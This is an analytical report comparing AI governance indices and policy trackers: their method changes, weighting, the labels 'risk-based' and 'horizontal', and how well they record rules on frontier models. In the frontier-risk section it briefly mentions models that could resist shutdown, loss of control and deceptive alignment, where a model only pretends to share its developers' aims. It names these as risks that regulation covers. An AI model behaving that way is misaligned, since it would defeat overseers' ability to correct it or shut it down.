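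The IMF's index can still be useful. It was meant to measure how well an economy could absorb AI, and rich, diversified economies probably can absorb it more easily. But it becomes misleading when a reader treats a high score as a sign of good AI policy. Mandon therefore compares each country's score with the score its economic complexity would predict. Countries that beat both this prediction and their income group's average count as overperformers. Singapore is one, but the United States is not, because its high score is about what its economy would predict. Rwanda is the only low-income overperformer. The gap between actual and predicted scores could still reflect many things besides policy, but it is a better starting point than the raw ranking for finding governments to learn from.

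Index makers can also weaken the link with income by using only indicators that concern AI. The OECD (2026) did this with its OECD.AI Index, which uses 28 such indicators to track how well governments implement the OECD's AI recommendation. The index covers only OECD member countries, which differ less in income than the 174 countries in the IMF's index.

Levy Yeyati proposes two replacements for the current indices. The first would recombine the components of existing indices into a single composite with six pillars. Where two sources measure nearly the same thing, it would include one and use the other as a check, so that the same statistic isn't counted twice. The second would let governments choose modules and weights that suit their own priorities, and would produce no ranking. Without a ranking, governments would have less incentive to invest just to raise their position, but countries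 would be hard to compare, as Levy Yeyati accepts.

### Breaks in the series

Readers often compare a country's rank from one year to the next, which works only if the method stays the same. Oxford Insights changed its method a great deal between 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How ready is a government to implement AI in public services? | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
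| Indicators | 40 | 69 |
| Dimensions | 10 | 14 |
| Pillars | 3 | 6 |
| Countries | 188 | 195 |

Iida and colleagues give good reasons for the change. Governments also buy, regulate and promote AI, and a question about public services alone missed those roles. But a country's change in rank between the two editions now reflects both its government's actions and Oxford Insights' new method, and the published ranks don't show how much each contributed. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation presented the country's move to 40th place as a 14-place climb in a single year. Ukraine may well have improved, but two ranks produced by different methods aren't enough to show it.

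Iida and colleagues note that China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, and attribute the rise to growing evidence of its capabilities. They add that its true position is probably higher still, because outsiders struggle to get information about its government's projects. The rise could reflect Chinese progress, better evidence or the new indicators. Applying the 2025 method to the 2024 data, or the old method to the new data, would show how much of the rise remains with the method held constant.

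Oxford Insights left seven countries out of its 2024 ranking for lack of data, but included all of them in 2025. One is North Korea, ranked 167th. Its score of 33.8 for the development and diffusion of AI is higher than those of Argentina, Peru and Uruguay. If Oxford Insights still imputes missing values from regional peers, part of this score may come from the data of richer East Asian countries. That is a guess, but a result like this would justify marking estimated values in the published table.

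GIRAI has a similar break between its first two editions. The United States came 5th in the first, with 72.8 points, and 27th in the second, with 53.3. In between, Adams and colleagues reorganised the dimensions, changed how general conditions enter the score and stopped recording the work of universities and companies. That last change may have hurt the United States in particular. The revocation of Biden's executive order also changed American policy in this period. The penalty explains hardly any of the fall in rank, because without it the United States would have come 26th.

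Oxford Insights plans to refine its approach again for 2026, so the next edition may not be comparable with this one either.

### How much the ranks depend on the weights

A sensitivity test shows how much a ranking depends on its makers' choices. The makers recalculate the scores many times with different weights, normalisation methods and ways of filling in missing data, then report the range of ranks that each country receives. Readers can trust that a country belongs near the top if it stays between 4th and 7th place, but they learn little from its official rank if it moves between 5th and 20th.

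Index producers differ in how easily they let readers test a ranking. Stanford HAI offers a per-capita ranking and lets readers adjust the weights, while the Tortoise index has fixed weights, according to Puerta Pereira. Oxford Insights and the GIRAI team each publish one official ranking, but outsiders can download the data and run their own tests.

If each country's six pillar scores in the corrected Oxford table are averaged with equal weights, the ranking differs from the official one, so Oxford Insights must combine the pillars in some other way. With equal weights, Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th, mainly because it scores very high on resilience, the pillar that covers how a society copes with the changes AI brings. China would fall from 8th to 12th. The United States, France and the United Kingdom would keep the first three places. The official weights may be better than equal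 ones, but the top three places depend much less on the choice of weights than the places just below them.

Small gaps between scores are another reason for caution. In the AGILE figures that Levy Yeyati reproduces, China leads the United States by 70.1 to 69.9. Zeng and colleagues scored 43 indicators for each country, so a slightly different judgement on one of them, such as the lower mark for the revoked executive order, could have put the United States first.

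Adams and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties in their own report by relying mostly on counts instead of scores. They explain that scoring evidence involves choices readers may not be able to see. For example, they consider an average score of 28 for children's rights less informative than the fact that 55 countries have a framework on the subject. The count still depends on the inclusion rules and the coding, but not on weights, imputation or penalties.

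## What "risk-based" and "horizontal versus vertical" mean as categories

Trackers and comparative studies often sum up a country's approach to AI in a word or two instead of a score. The AI Policy Observatory, for example, describes both the European Union and Japan as "risk-based". In the EU, the label refers to a law that bans some uses of AI and sets fines for violations. In Japan, it refers mainly to voluntary guidance, with new rules only where companies can't manage a risk on their own. Sorting countries by this label would put two very different systems in the same group.

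The other popular labels are "horizontal", for rules that apply to AI across sectors, and "vertical", for rules that cover one sector, use or technology. Sources disagree about which label fits some countries, partly because they use the words to mean different things.

### Four meanings of "risk-based"

Lawmakers can base duties on how AI is used, with heavier duties for more dangerous uses. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. A system that screens job applicants is "high-risk", so its provider must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The provider of a chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and the Act leaves most other systems alone. Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, is similar but names only two levels, excessive and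 high risk.

Lawmakers can also tier duties by a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of their intended use.

Tiers based on a system's use and tiers based on a model's compute cover different systems. A small model that ranks job applicants falls into the EU's high-risk tier but far below any compute threshold. A huge general-purpose model that its developer hasn't yet built into a product exceeds the threshold but has no particular use for a regulator to classify.

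A law can also require companies to assess risks themselves. South Korea's AI Framework Act requires certain companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, and to send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST helps companies do similar work, but it is voluntary.

Finally, "risk-based" can describe how officials spend their time. The Korean government has promised companies a grace period of at least a year after the Act took effect in January 2026. According to the AI Policy Observatory, officials will open investigations during this period only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life or a violation of fundamental rights. The grace period lowers a company's chance of being investigated without changing its legal duties.

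These meanings can conflict. The Japanese government's AI study group called for a case-by-case, "risk-based" approach in February 2025 and contrasted it with uniform rules triggered by a model's size or number of users. The group was using "risk-based" to argue against the kind of threshold that Biden's order had relied on.

None of the four meanings implies that a rule is binding. In 2025, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office published a voluntary guideline that sorts uses of generative AI into unacceptable, high, limited and low risk, which are almost exactly the EU's tiers. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, is a statute that refers to risk classification and high-risk AI, but it leaves most of the details to later rules. The AI Policy Observatory warns against presenting it as a working risk-based regime. A keyword search for "high-risk AI" would probably return both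 documents alongside the EU AI Act.

### Two meanings of "horizontal"

"Horizontal" can describe a rule that applies in every sector, or a country that has put its AI rules into one general law. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a horizontal AI law and chose to adapt existing laws, most of them sector-specific. But it also expects to amend the Data Protection Act and the Product Liability Act, which the AI Policy Observatory describes as horizontally applicable. Switzerland would then have horizontal rules that affect AI without a horizontal AI law.

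Some writers add a third idea, central enforcement. The AI Policy Observatory calls South Korea's Act horizontal because a single agency oversees uniform rules. But a general law can also have several enforcers. Nigeria, for example, may pass a general AI law while leaving finance, data protection and consumer regulators to enforce rules in their own fields.

Horizontal scope doesn't imply binding force either. Singapore's approach consists mainly of voluntary guidance, but Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes describe it as mostly horizontal in *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy*, a 2024 report for CEIMIA, a non-profit AI centre in Montreal. Singapore also offers companies AI Verify, a toolkit for testing their systems and checking their governance.

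"Vertical" is just as loose. It can refer to a sector such as medicine, a use such as hiring, or a technology such as deepfakes. China is difficult to label mainly because a rule about one technology can apply in every sector, which makes it vertical in one respect and horizontal in another.

### Six regimes

The EU AI Act is a single law that applies across sectors, but it has separate tiers for uses and for models. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, covered uses of AI. After generative AI spread in late 2022, negotiators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them, inform companies that build on them and respect copyright. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Office oversees the models, while national authorities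 oversee most AI systems. Sector laws, such as the regulation on medical devices, still apply alongside the Act.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, the high-risk tier, the best-known of the Act's use tiers, is therefore law but doesn't yet require anything of most companies.

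South Korea's Framework Act fits all four meanings of "risk-based". It sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses and safety duties for systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by decree. Companies must assess risks, and during the grace period, enforcement focuses on the worst harms. The law applies across sectors, but Korean ministries also have their own AI rules. An amendment in force since 21 July 2026 mainly reorganised the national AI committee and added protections for vulnerable groups.

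The Korean duties also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. The Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. The science ministry's guideline applies this duty only to businesses that deal directly with users, not to developers further up the chain.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 also applies across sectors. It lets the government issue guidance, request information and publish findings, but not penalise private companies, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain. Most of the binding duties are in sector laws. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis needs official approval, which can take more than five years. A company that wants to run driverless vehicles without human supervision needs approval from a prefecture's public safety commission. The AI Policy Observatory therefore considers it misleading to call Japan's approach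 "soft law".

China has issued separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes) and generative AI services. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to organisations that offer these services to the public, including through a programming interface, so they cover a chatbot that teaches mathematics as well as one that sells insurance. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is a risk tier based on a service's social influence rather than its sector or the model's computing power.

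The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI law. The government set out five principles for every sector (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles are horizontal and non-binding, while the binding rules mostly come from laws not specific to AI.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states supply many of the binding rules, usually for particular uses. The rule on bias audits for hiring tools in AGORA's codebook is typical. But not every state law is vertical. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever sector they serve.

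| Regime | Scope | Meaning of "risk-based" | Force | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cross-sector, alongside sector laws | Use tiers, model tiers, duty to assess risk | Binding; high-risk duties postponed | Providers and deployers of systems; model developers |
| South Korea's Framework Act | Cross-sector, alongside ministries' rules | All four meanings | Binding; fines largely on hold during grace period | Companies that develop AI or offer it to users |
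| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cross-sector, alongside sector laws | New rules only where voluntary efforts fail | Statute without private-sector penalties; sector laws binding | Mainly government; companies under sector laws |
| China's service rules | One type of service at a time, in any sector | Security assessment for influential services | Binding | Service providers |
| UK principles | Cross-sector, applied by sector regulators | Regulators judge risk in context | Principles non-binding; existing law binding | Regulators; companies under existing law |
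| US state laws | Mostly single uses; some cover frontier models | Varies; model tier in California | Binding within the state | Varies, for example employers or developers |

### How sources label the same countries

Three sources that use these labels agree on the clearest cases but differ on others. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) examines one instrument each from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. Ziosi and colleagues cover ten jurisdictions in two reports, and the AI Policy Observatory publishes summaries by legal researchers.

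| Jurisdiction | *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Ziosi and colleagues | AI Policy Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mainly horizontal | Mostly horizontal | Comprehensive and risk-based |
| Brazil (bill) | Mainly horizontal | Horizontal, through hard law | Comprehensive, centred on risk |
| South Korea | Not one of its five cases | Increasingly horizontal, through hard law | Horizontal, with sector rules alongside |
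| Japan | Not one of its five cases | Mostly horizontal, through soft law | Risk-based and sector-specific |
| United Kingdom | Not one of its five cases | Vertical | Sector-specific |
| United States | Vertical | Vertical | Sector-specific |

The two datasets differ most on Japan. Ziosi and colleagues emphasise the general guidance that applies to all businesses, although they also note that Japan amends sector laws. The AI Policy Observatory emphasises the sector laws. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who merged the datasets would have to record Japan as both horizontal and vertical. The Observatory's entry for Japan is also out of date. It is dated 30 June 2025 but still describes the AI Promotion Act as a bill, although parliament had passed it in May.

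The sources agree that South Korea's law is horizontal but differ on enforcement. Ziosi and colleagues, who studied an earlier draft, expected sector regulators to do most of the enforcing and found no sanctions for breaking the rules. The AI Policy Observatory describes one agency with the power to impose fines. The law changed between the two accounts, so part of the difference comes from timing rather than the researchers' judgement.

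The same seems to have happened with Brazil. Ziosi and colleagues expected a new central authority like the EU's. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classes Brazil's enforcement as decentralised, because the later bill relies on a network of sector regulators coordinated by the data protection authority. The two papers seem to describe different texts, but a reader could easily think they disagree about how to classify the same one.

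The reasons behind a label can also be weak. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* puts China between horizontal and vertical because its internet regulator issues narrow rules under broader statutes. That reason concerns the source of the regulator's powers, while the categories concern which sectors the rules cover. The paper calls the United States vertical, even though the US Federal Trade Commission also uses its broad power over unfair trade practices to deal with particular uses of AI.

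Calling a country "hybrid" doesn't solve the problem, because that word also has several meanings. The AI Policy Observatory uses it for Nigeria, where a general law may work alongside sector regulators, and for Taiwan, which combines a framework statute with guidance and sector rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* uses it for the EU, because the AI Act covers both uses of AI and general-purpose models. The paper also acknowledges that every framework mixes horizontal and vertical rules to some degree, so a careful compiler could call almost any country hybrid.

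### Replacing the labels with separate dimensions

One solution is to describe each feature of a regime separately. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* proposes eleven metrics, most of them about how a law works:

- Three concern the law's background: whether it has been adopted, whether it is new or adapts older law, and how developed the country's other digital laws are.
- Reach covers whether the rules apply to industry, government or individuals.
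- Enforcement, sanctions and operationalisation cover matters such as audits, fines and technical standards.
- International cooperation and stakeholder consultation cover links to global principles and the role of companies and civil society.
- Regulatory approach separates preventive duties (ex ante) from remedies after harm (ex post).
- Regulation layer separates rules on technologies, such as foundation models, from rules on applications, such as social scoring.

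The reach metric separates requirements on industry from instructions to government, a distinction the label "binding" does not show. Executive Order 14110 contained only one direct requirement for industry, the duty to report on very large models, and the rest mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. The regulation layer metric is also useful because it separates model tiers from use tiers, which the label "risk-based" combines.

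According to its abstract, the paper classifies regimes as horizontal or sectoral, but this is not one of its eleven metrics. Its discussion labels the United States vertical because of sector laws, yet the only American instrument it codes is Biden's order, which applied to large models in any sector. The label and the coded data therefore describe different parts of American policy.

Canada's entry is inconsistent too. The discussion groups Canada with the EU and Brazil as regulating both applications and general-purpose technology, but the detailed table records that Canada's proposed AI and Data Act does not directly target general-purpose models. The table may describe an earlier text, since the discussion refers to updates to the proposal, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The researchers met regularly to settle discrepancies in their coding, but they don't report how often they disagreed,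 for example with a kappa.

Ziosi and colleagues use seven categories: the definition of AI, key aims, scope, approach to risk, regulatory requirements, monitoring and enforcement, and flexibility. They can therefore label each part of a regime separately instead of labelling the whole country. They describe Japan as decentralised in its approach to risk, mostly horizontal in its requirements, and reliant on companies' self-governance for enforcement. This is much more informative than a single label and explains why another source could reasonably call Japan sector-specific.

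The two projects disagree about soft law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* criticises CEIMIA's framework for treating voluntary guidelines alongside enforceable rules, which could make people think they have more protection than they do. Ziosi and colleagues include soft law because many governments prefer it, and a study of hard law alone would miss those governments' approach. They define both terms and often specify which one they mean, so the criticism matters mostly for readers who rely on the labels without the explanations.

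*Comparing Apples to Oranges* also excludes countries that rely on soft law, such as principles and guidelines, so it can't show how a voluntary horizontal regime differs from a binding one. Its focus on binding law proved hard to maintain. Of the five instruments it compares, Canada's and Brazil's were still bills, and President Trump had revoked the American order before the paper appeared. Only the European and Chinese instruments were in force. The metrics can still be used after such changes, as the researchers intended, but the country results go out of date.

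Some of these difficulties come from choosing one instrument to represent a country. Prabhakar and colleagues instead compare each country's "portfolio" of official instruments and link every score to the provision that supports it. They assess legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation. An analyst using this method could record both Japan's non-binding general guidance and its binding medical rules, but the method takes far more work than assigning a label.

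### How GIRAI scores scope and force

In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adams and colleagues record separately whether each framework that covers one of the index's 17 policy topics is binding and whether it is horizontal or vertical. Users can therefore look for binding vertical rules, for example, instead of relying on one national label.

The scores, however, turn some of these facts into a judgement about quality. A binding framework earns more points than a non-binding one, so the index rewards hard law by design. The report leaves the details of how it scores horizontal and vertical scope to a separate methodology document, and its general description doesn't establish whether scope itself earns extra points.

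A broad statute may still have an advantage, because the index gives more points for broader thematic coverage and a single law, such as the AI Act, can cover many topics. A country that regulates through separate sector laws may need many instruments to match it. This is an inference from the index's design, and the researchers reduce the problem by also accepting general laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

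The published results suggest that the preference for binding rules doesn't determine a country's position. On the AI Policy pillar, the United Kingdom scores 70.7 without an AI statute, ahead of Ireland at 66.5 and Spain at 63.0. Japan scores 48.7 and South Korea 42.5, although Korea had already published its Framework Act when the evidence window closed. EU members also differ widely under the same EU law, with the Netherlands at 76.5 and Croatia at 41.7. Other items, such as budgets and implementation, also matter.

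The preference for hard law probably affects poorer countries more. Adams and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the framework cases in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. They defend the preference by arguing that soft law alone can't give people enforceable rights or hold governments and companies to account. That is reasonable for an index with human rights as its standard, but a reader who wants to know which countries have thoughtful AI policies may not want binding frameworks to earn extra points. Recalculating the scores without those points would show how much the preference affects them.

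### The case for keeping the labels

Despite these problems, the labels are useful shorthand for how a country organises its rules. They can help a lawyer decide where to start, though they don't answer the legal question. A lawyer whose company is about to sell software in the EU can infer from "horizontal" that one law may cover all its products, so the company should classify each of them. For the UK, the same lawyer can infer from "vertical" that the company should find out which regulators oversee its customers.

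The labels can also help analysts anticipate likely problems. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* suggests that horizontal laws offer broad protection but may adapt poorly to new technology, while sector laws adapt more easily but may lead to uneven enforcement. The AI Policy Observatory expects South Korea's Framework Act to overlap with the work of the country's communications, privacy and financial regulators. An analyst who knew that the Act was labelled "horizontal" and that Korea already had strong sector regulators could anticipate that overlap.

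The labels are a less reliable guide to compliance costs. A company selling diagnostic software in Japan, which many people associate with soft law, may wait years for approval. A company selling a general chatbot in South Korea has to comply with a binding horizontal law, but its main duty may be to tell users about the AI, and officials are unlikely to fine it during the grace period. The cost depends much more on the product and the particular duty than on whether the country's approach is horizontal.

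Compilers could use slightly longer, more precise labels. "Binding, cross-sector, tiered by use and model" describes the EU far better than "risk-based", and "voluntary across sectors, binding in some" would suffice for Japan. In their introduction to the IAPP tracker, Simpson and colleagues distinguish comprehensive laws, laws for specific uses, national strategies and voluntary guidelines. These categories convey scope and legal force without either of the disputed labels, although they don't separate use tiers from model tiers.

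## Whether the records track frontier or catastrophic risk

Even a precise label, such as "binding, cross-sector, tiered by use and model", doesn't show whether anyone could stop a dangerous model. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are those on the few companies that train the most capable models. Their choices in training determine whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or could resist shutdown, and those capabilities carry over to every product built on the model. Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals such capabilities, so an official who inspects only hiring software or medical devices may never find them.

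### What a frontier record should contain

A record of rules for frontier AI would need to show which developers they cover, what those developers must do before and after releasing a model, whether the duties are binding, and who can order a model off the market.

Several lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but the developer knows the figure before release. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, only the EU and South Korea tie duties to a property of the model itself. California, which is outside the sample, also does so in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

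| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Framework Act and decree | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, but the developer can contest this | One of three conditions, with tests of how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are | The model counts as a frontier model; the main duties also depend on the developer's revenue |
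| Assessment and disclosure | Risk assessment and adversarial testing | Risk assessment and management | Publishing a frontier AI framework and transparency reports |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | None in the Act or decree | Critical safety incidents |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's test for systemic risk, unless its developer successfully contested the classification, but would fall below the other two thresholds. The choice of threshold also affects which countries count as hosts of frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold, which excludes France and Canada, although Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there. France, Canada or both might qualify under the EU's lower threshold.

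Legal force is harder to record in one field. The duties in the EU AI Act are binding, but the most detailed instructions for meeting them are in the voluntary code of practice. The Digital Omnibus removed the European Commission's power to give such a code general validity, and no harmonised technical standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Schwab and colleagues list duties under California's SB 53 that require developers to publish and report. These duties are useful to the public but don't let the state take a model off the market.

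### Six sources against the checklist

The makers of the six sources below had other purposes, and none of them records all four facts.

| Source | Developers covered | Duties before and after release | Legal force | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI | No | Partly, by topic | Yes | Only whether an implementing body exists |
| Oxford index | No | No | Partly | No |
| IMF index | No | No | No | No |
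| AGILE | No | No | Partly | No |
| IAPP tracker | No separate field | No separate field | Partly | No separate field |
| OECD Navigator | No separate field | No separate field | Mainly status | No separate field |

GIRAI does best on legal force, because Adams and colleagues record whether each framework is binding. They state that they do not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of technology companies and AI developers. Their focus on national-level rules seems to exclude SB 53, though the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, one day before their evidence window closed.

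GIRAI has a Safety and Security indicator, and about 30 countries gained a framework in this area between the two editions. They include Bhutan, Libya and Belgium, and nine of the ten European ones qualify through the EU AI Act. But Adams and colleagues describe most of this governance as technical safeguards, such as robustness, reliability and protection against failure or misuse. The indicator also makes up only 3 per cent of a country's score before penalties, so even excellent rules for frontier developers would barely change the total. The penalty for unacceptable uses covers AI weapons and AI-driven cyberattacks, but it applies to governments' use of AI rather than to the systems developers build.

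The Oxford and IMF indices measure how well a state or an economy could use AI, so there was little reason for them to cover what developers must do. A government could score highly on both without any rules for frontier models.

Zeng and colleagues lowered the United States' AGILE score because Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The score therefore reflected a change in frontier policy, but only as a lower mark for AI legislation, and a reader couldn't tell from it that a reporting duty had disappeared. Their principle that governance should match AI development implies that the countries with the most advanced models should have the strictest governance. Yet the total score includes a pillar for AI development, so a strong AI sector raises a country's score instead of raising the standard it must meet.

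The table's answers for the Oxford index and AGILE are based on each index's stated aims and structure. One of the Oxford index's 69 indicators or AGILE's 43 may still relate to a frontier rule, but a country's overall score would not show it.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the IAPP tracker and the OECD Navigator show that an instrument exists and what stage it has reached, but leave out what it requires, who must comply and what happens to anyone who doesn't. They also don't separate rules for general-purpose AI from rules for any technology. Schwab and colleagues had an interest in pointing out this gap because their own dataset fills it, but the criticism fits the design of both sources. A lawyer could still follow an IAPP entry to the EU AI Act and find the developer duties there. Schwab and colleagues also started their own search for instruments from the OECD's database, so it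 is evidently useful for finding them.

### A map of individual duties

Schwab and colleagues designed their dataset to answer questions much like those in the checklist. It covers twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. In 101 instruments from these jurisdictions, they found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Together, these four areas span the stages from first assessing a risk to reporting actual harm.

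Most governments address these subjects, but most of their provisions are not binding. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the paper's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. Taiwan might explain the difference, because it has provisions on evaluation in the summary table but none in the text. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Ten jurisdictions are listed as having no binding provisions. The United Arab Emirates appears to be one of them, although it has some that apply only in a financial free zone in Dubai.

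Japan and Kenya have horizontal instruments in all four areas and no hard law in any of them. A tracker that recorded only scope would group them with the EU, the only jurisdiction with binding horizontal rules in every area. The total number of provisions can also be misleading. Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions are binding, but all twelve are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

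Evaluation has the widest gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding. The team found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it, and 90 of them allow or require self-assessment. Only six of the 136 are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model.

The paper is inconsistent about whether South Korea imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU does. The detailed findings, however, list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act beside Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and a later passage describes Korea as having its own binding chain of assessment and evaluation duties. The detailed findings are probably more accurate, which would make Korea the only non-EU jurisdiction in the sample with such a duty.

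Few provisions mention the most serious risks. Among the provisions on risk assessment, eleven cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and eleven cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can't reliably correct or shut down, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights. Six of the eleven weapons provisions concern assessment before release, and five of those six are in EU instruments. South Korea's Act mentions no catastrophic risk, although its decree includes a compute threshold.

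Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Officials can test for a capability before release, but they usually can't punish a use until someone has misused the system. Only one prohibition concerns help with weapons of mass destruction, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. These counts do not show that governments permit such harms, because existing criminal law may already forbid some of the worst uses and the dataset excludes defence and national security.

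Most governments also lack a body that can both discover a dangerous capability and respond to it. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests frontier models that companies choose to submit. If it found a serious danger, it would need the company's cooperation or another public body's powers to keep the model off the market.

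Schwab and colleagues expect their results to make the EU look more complete than a neutral framework would, because they built their definitions and categories partly from the EU AI Act. They tried to reduce this effect by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the Act does and by accepting narrower definitions, such as those of generative AI. They also studied only what instruments require, not whether anyone complies. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japanese companies may have less freedom than the country's lack of hard law suggests.

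One researcher covered each jurisdiction. Outside experts checked the findings for all twenty, but the paper gives no figure for how often two coders would agree. A language model proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher then checked it against the source. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models. The dataset is therefore good evidence about how other governments respond to these models, but it can't show whether the United States and China control them.

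### Dangerous capabilities in the American record

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's machine coding of AGORA, the mainly American archive, partly fills that gap. Of the 24 risks in its scheme, the five most covered were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure (a result the team has since withdrawn), lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five least covered were AI welfare and rights, risks from AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

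Dangerous capabilities, weapons and loss of control appear in neither list, so they must fall somewhere among the other fourteen risks. That is too vague to show whether American lawmakers neglect them. The names of the top categories could easily mislead someone looking for frontier policy. Rules on security weaknesses protect AI systems from attackers, but do not necessarily address attackers who use AI. "Lack of capability" concerns systems that fail at their task, which is nearly the opposite of a dangerous capability.

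Users can filter the MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive charts for enacted documents that mention a compute threshold, which comes close to the first item on the checklist. The Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a newer tool that displays incidents and governance documents for a chosen risk side by side. Either tool could produce a list of texts to read, but neither the filter nor a coverage score shows who can stop a model. Filtering for enacted documents is essential because the collection is mostly proposals.

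AGORA's coverage does not seem to follow the size of the risks. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, another MIT study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Even with better mitigation, five risks remained above a 10 per cent threshold: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Two of these, environmental harm and the centralisation of power, are among the five risks that AGORA's documents cover least. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the 10 per cent figures are judgements and the archive leaves out older laws on the environment and competition.

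Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 instruments against 29 categories of risk, with bleaker results. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not address the risk, and 3 meant it had both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. Eleven categories scored close to zero, including monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Franklin found the strongest coverage of frontier risks in companies' own policies, which no outside body enforces.

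That average is low partly because it covers all 29 risks. An instrument that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would average only 0.10, though it might be an excellent law. Franklin also appears to have been the only scorer, so the results depend on one person's reading. The finding that companies' policies contain the most detailed frontier provisions is more useful than the average, because it means a tracker limited to public law would miss much of the relevant text.

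### Three tests from 2026

Three events in 2026 changed who could control frontier models. In June, the US government forced a company to withdraw two of them. In August, the EU gained enforcement powers over developers. In September, American companies signed an accord with the White House. Each dataset could include only the events that happened before its closing date.

| Source | Evidence ends | Events it could include by date |
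|---|---|---|
| IMF index | 2023 | None |
| AGILE | Published July 2025 | None |
| GIRAI | 30 September 2025 | None |
| Oxford index | Published December 2025 | None |
| MIT map of AGORA | 23 March 2026 | None |
| Schwab and colleagues | 30 July 2026 | June withdrawal, but the United States is out of scope |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | 15 August 2026 | June withdrawal and EU powers |

The IAPP and the OECD maintain live inventories, so their staff could have added all three events. An event's legal form partly determines whether it would fit their records.

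Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order issued the same month as the withdrawal called for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Someone coding the order from its text would correctly record it as voluntary, but the article argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

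This is the clearest answer in the United States to who can stop a model, but a count of AI laws would miss it because Congress passed no bill and the power came from trade controls. A published order about specific AI models might qualify for AGORA, but the export control law behind it would not. Schwab and colleagues leave out national security instruments, which is sensible for a dataset built on public documents but may exclude the most forceful controls. Prabhakar and colleagues discuss American export controls on chips but don't mention the withdrawal, which happened two months before their cutoff.

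Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The count of EU laws did not change that day, because Parliament and the Council had passed the law granting these powers two years earlier. Schwab and colleagues include the AI Office's powers, but they closed their dataset three days before enforcement began.

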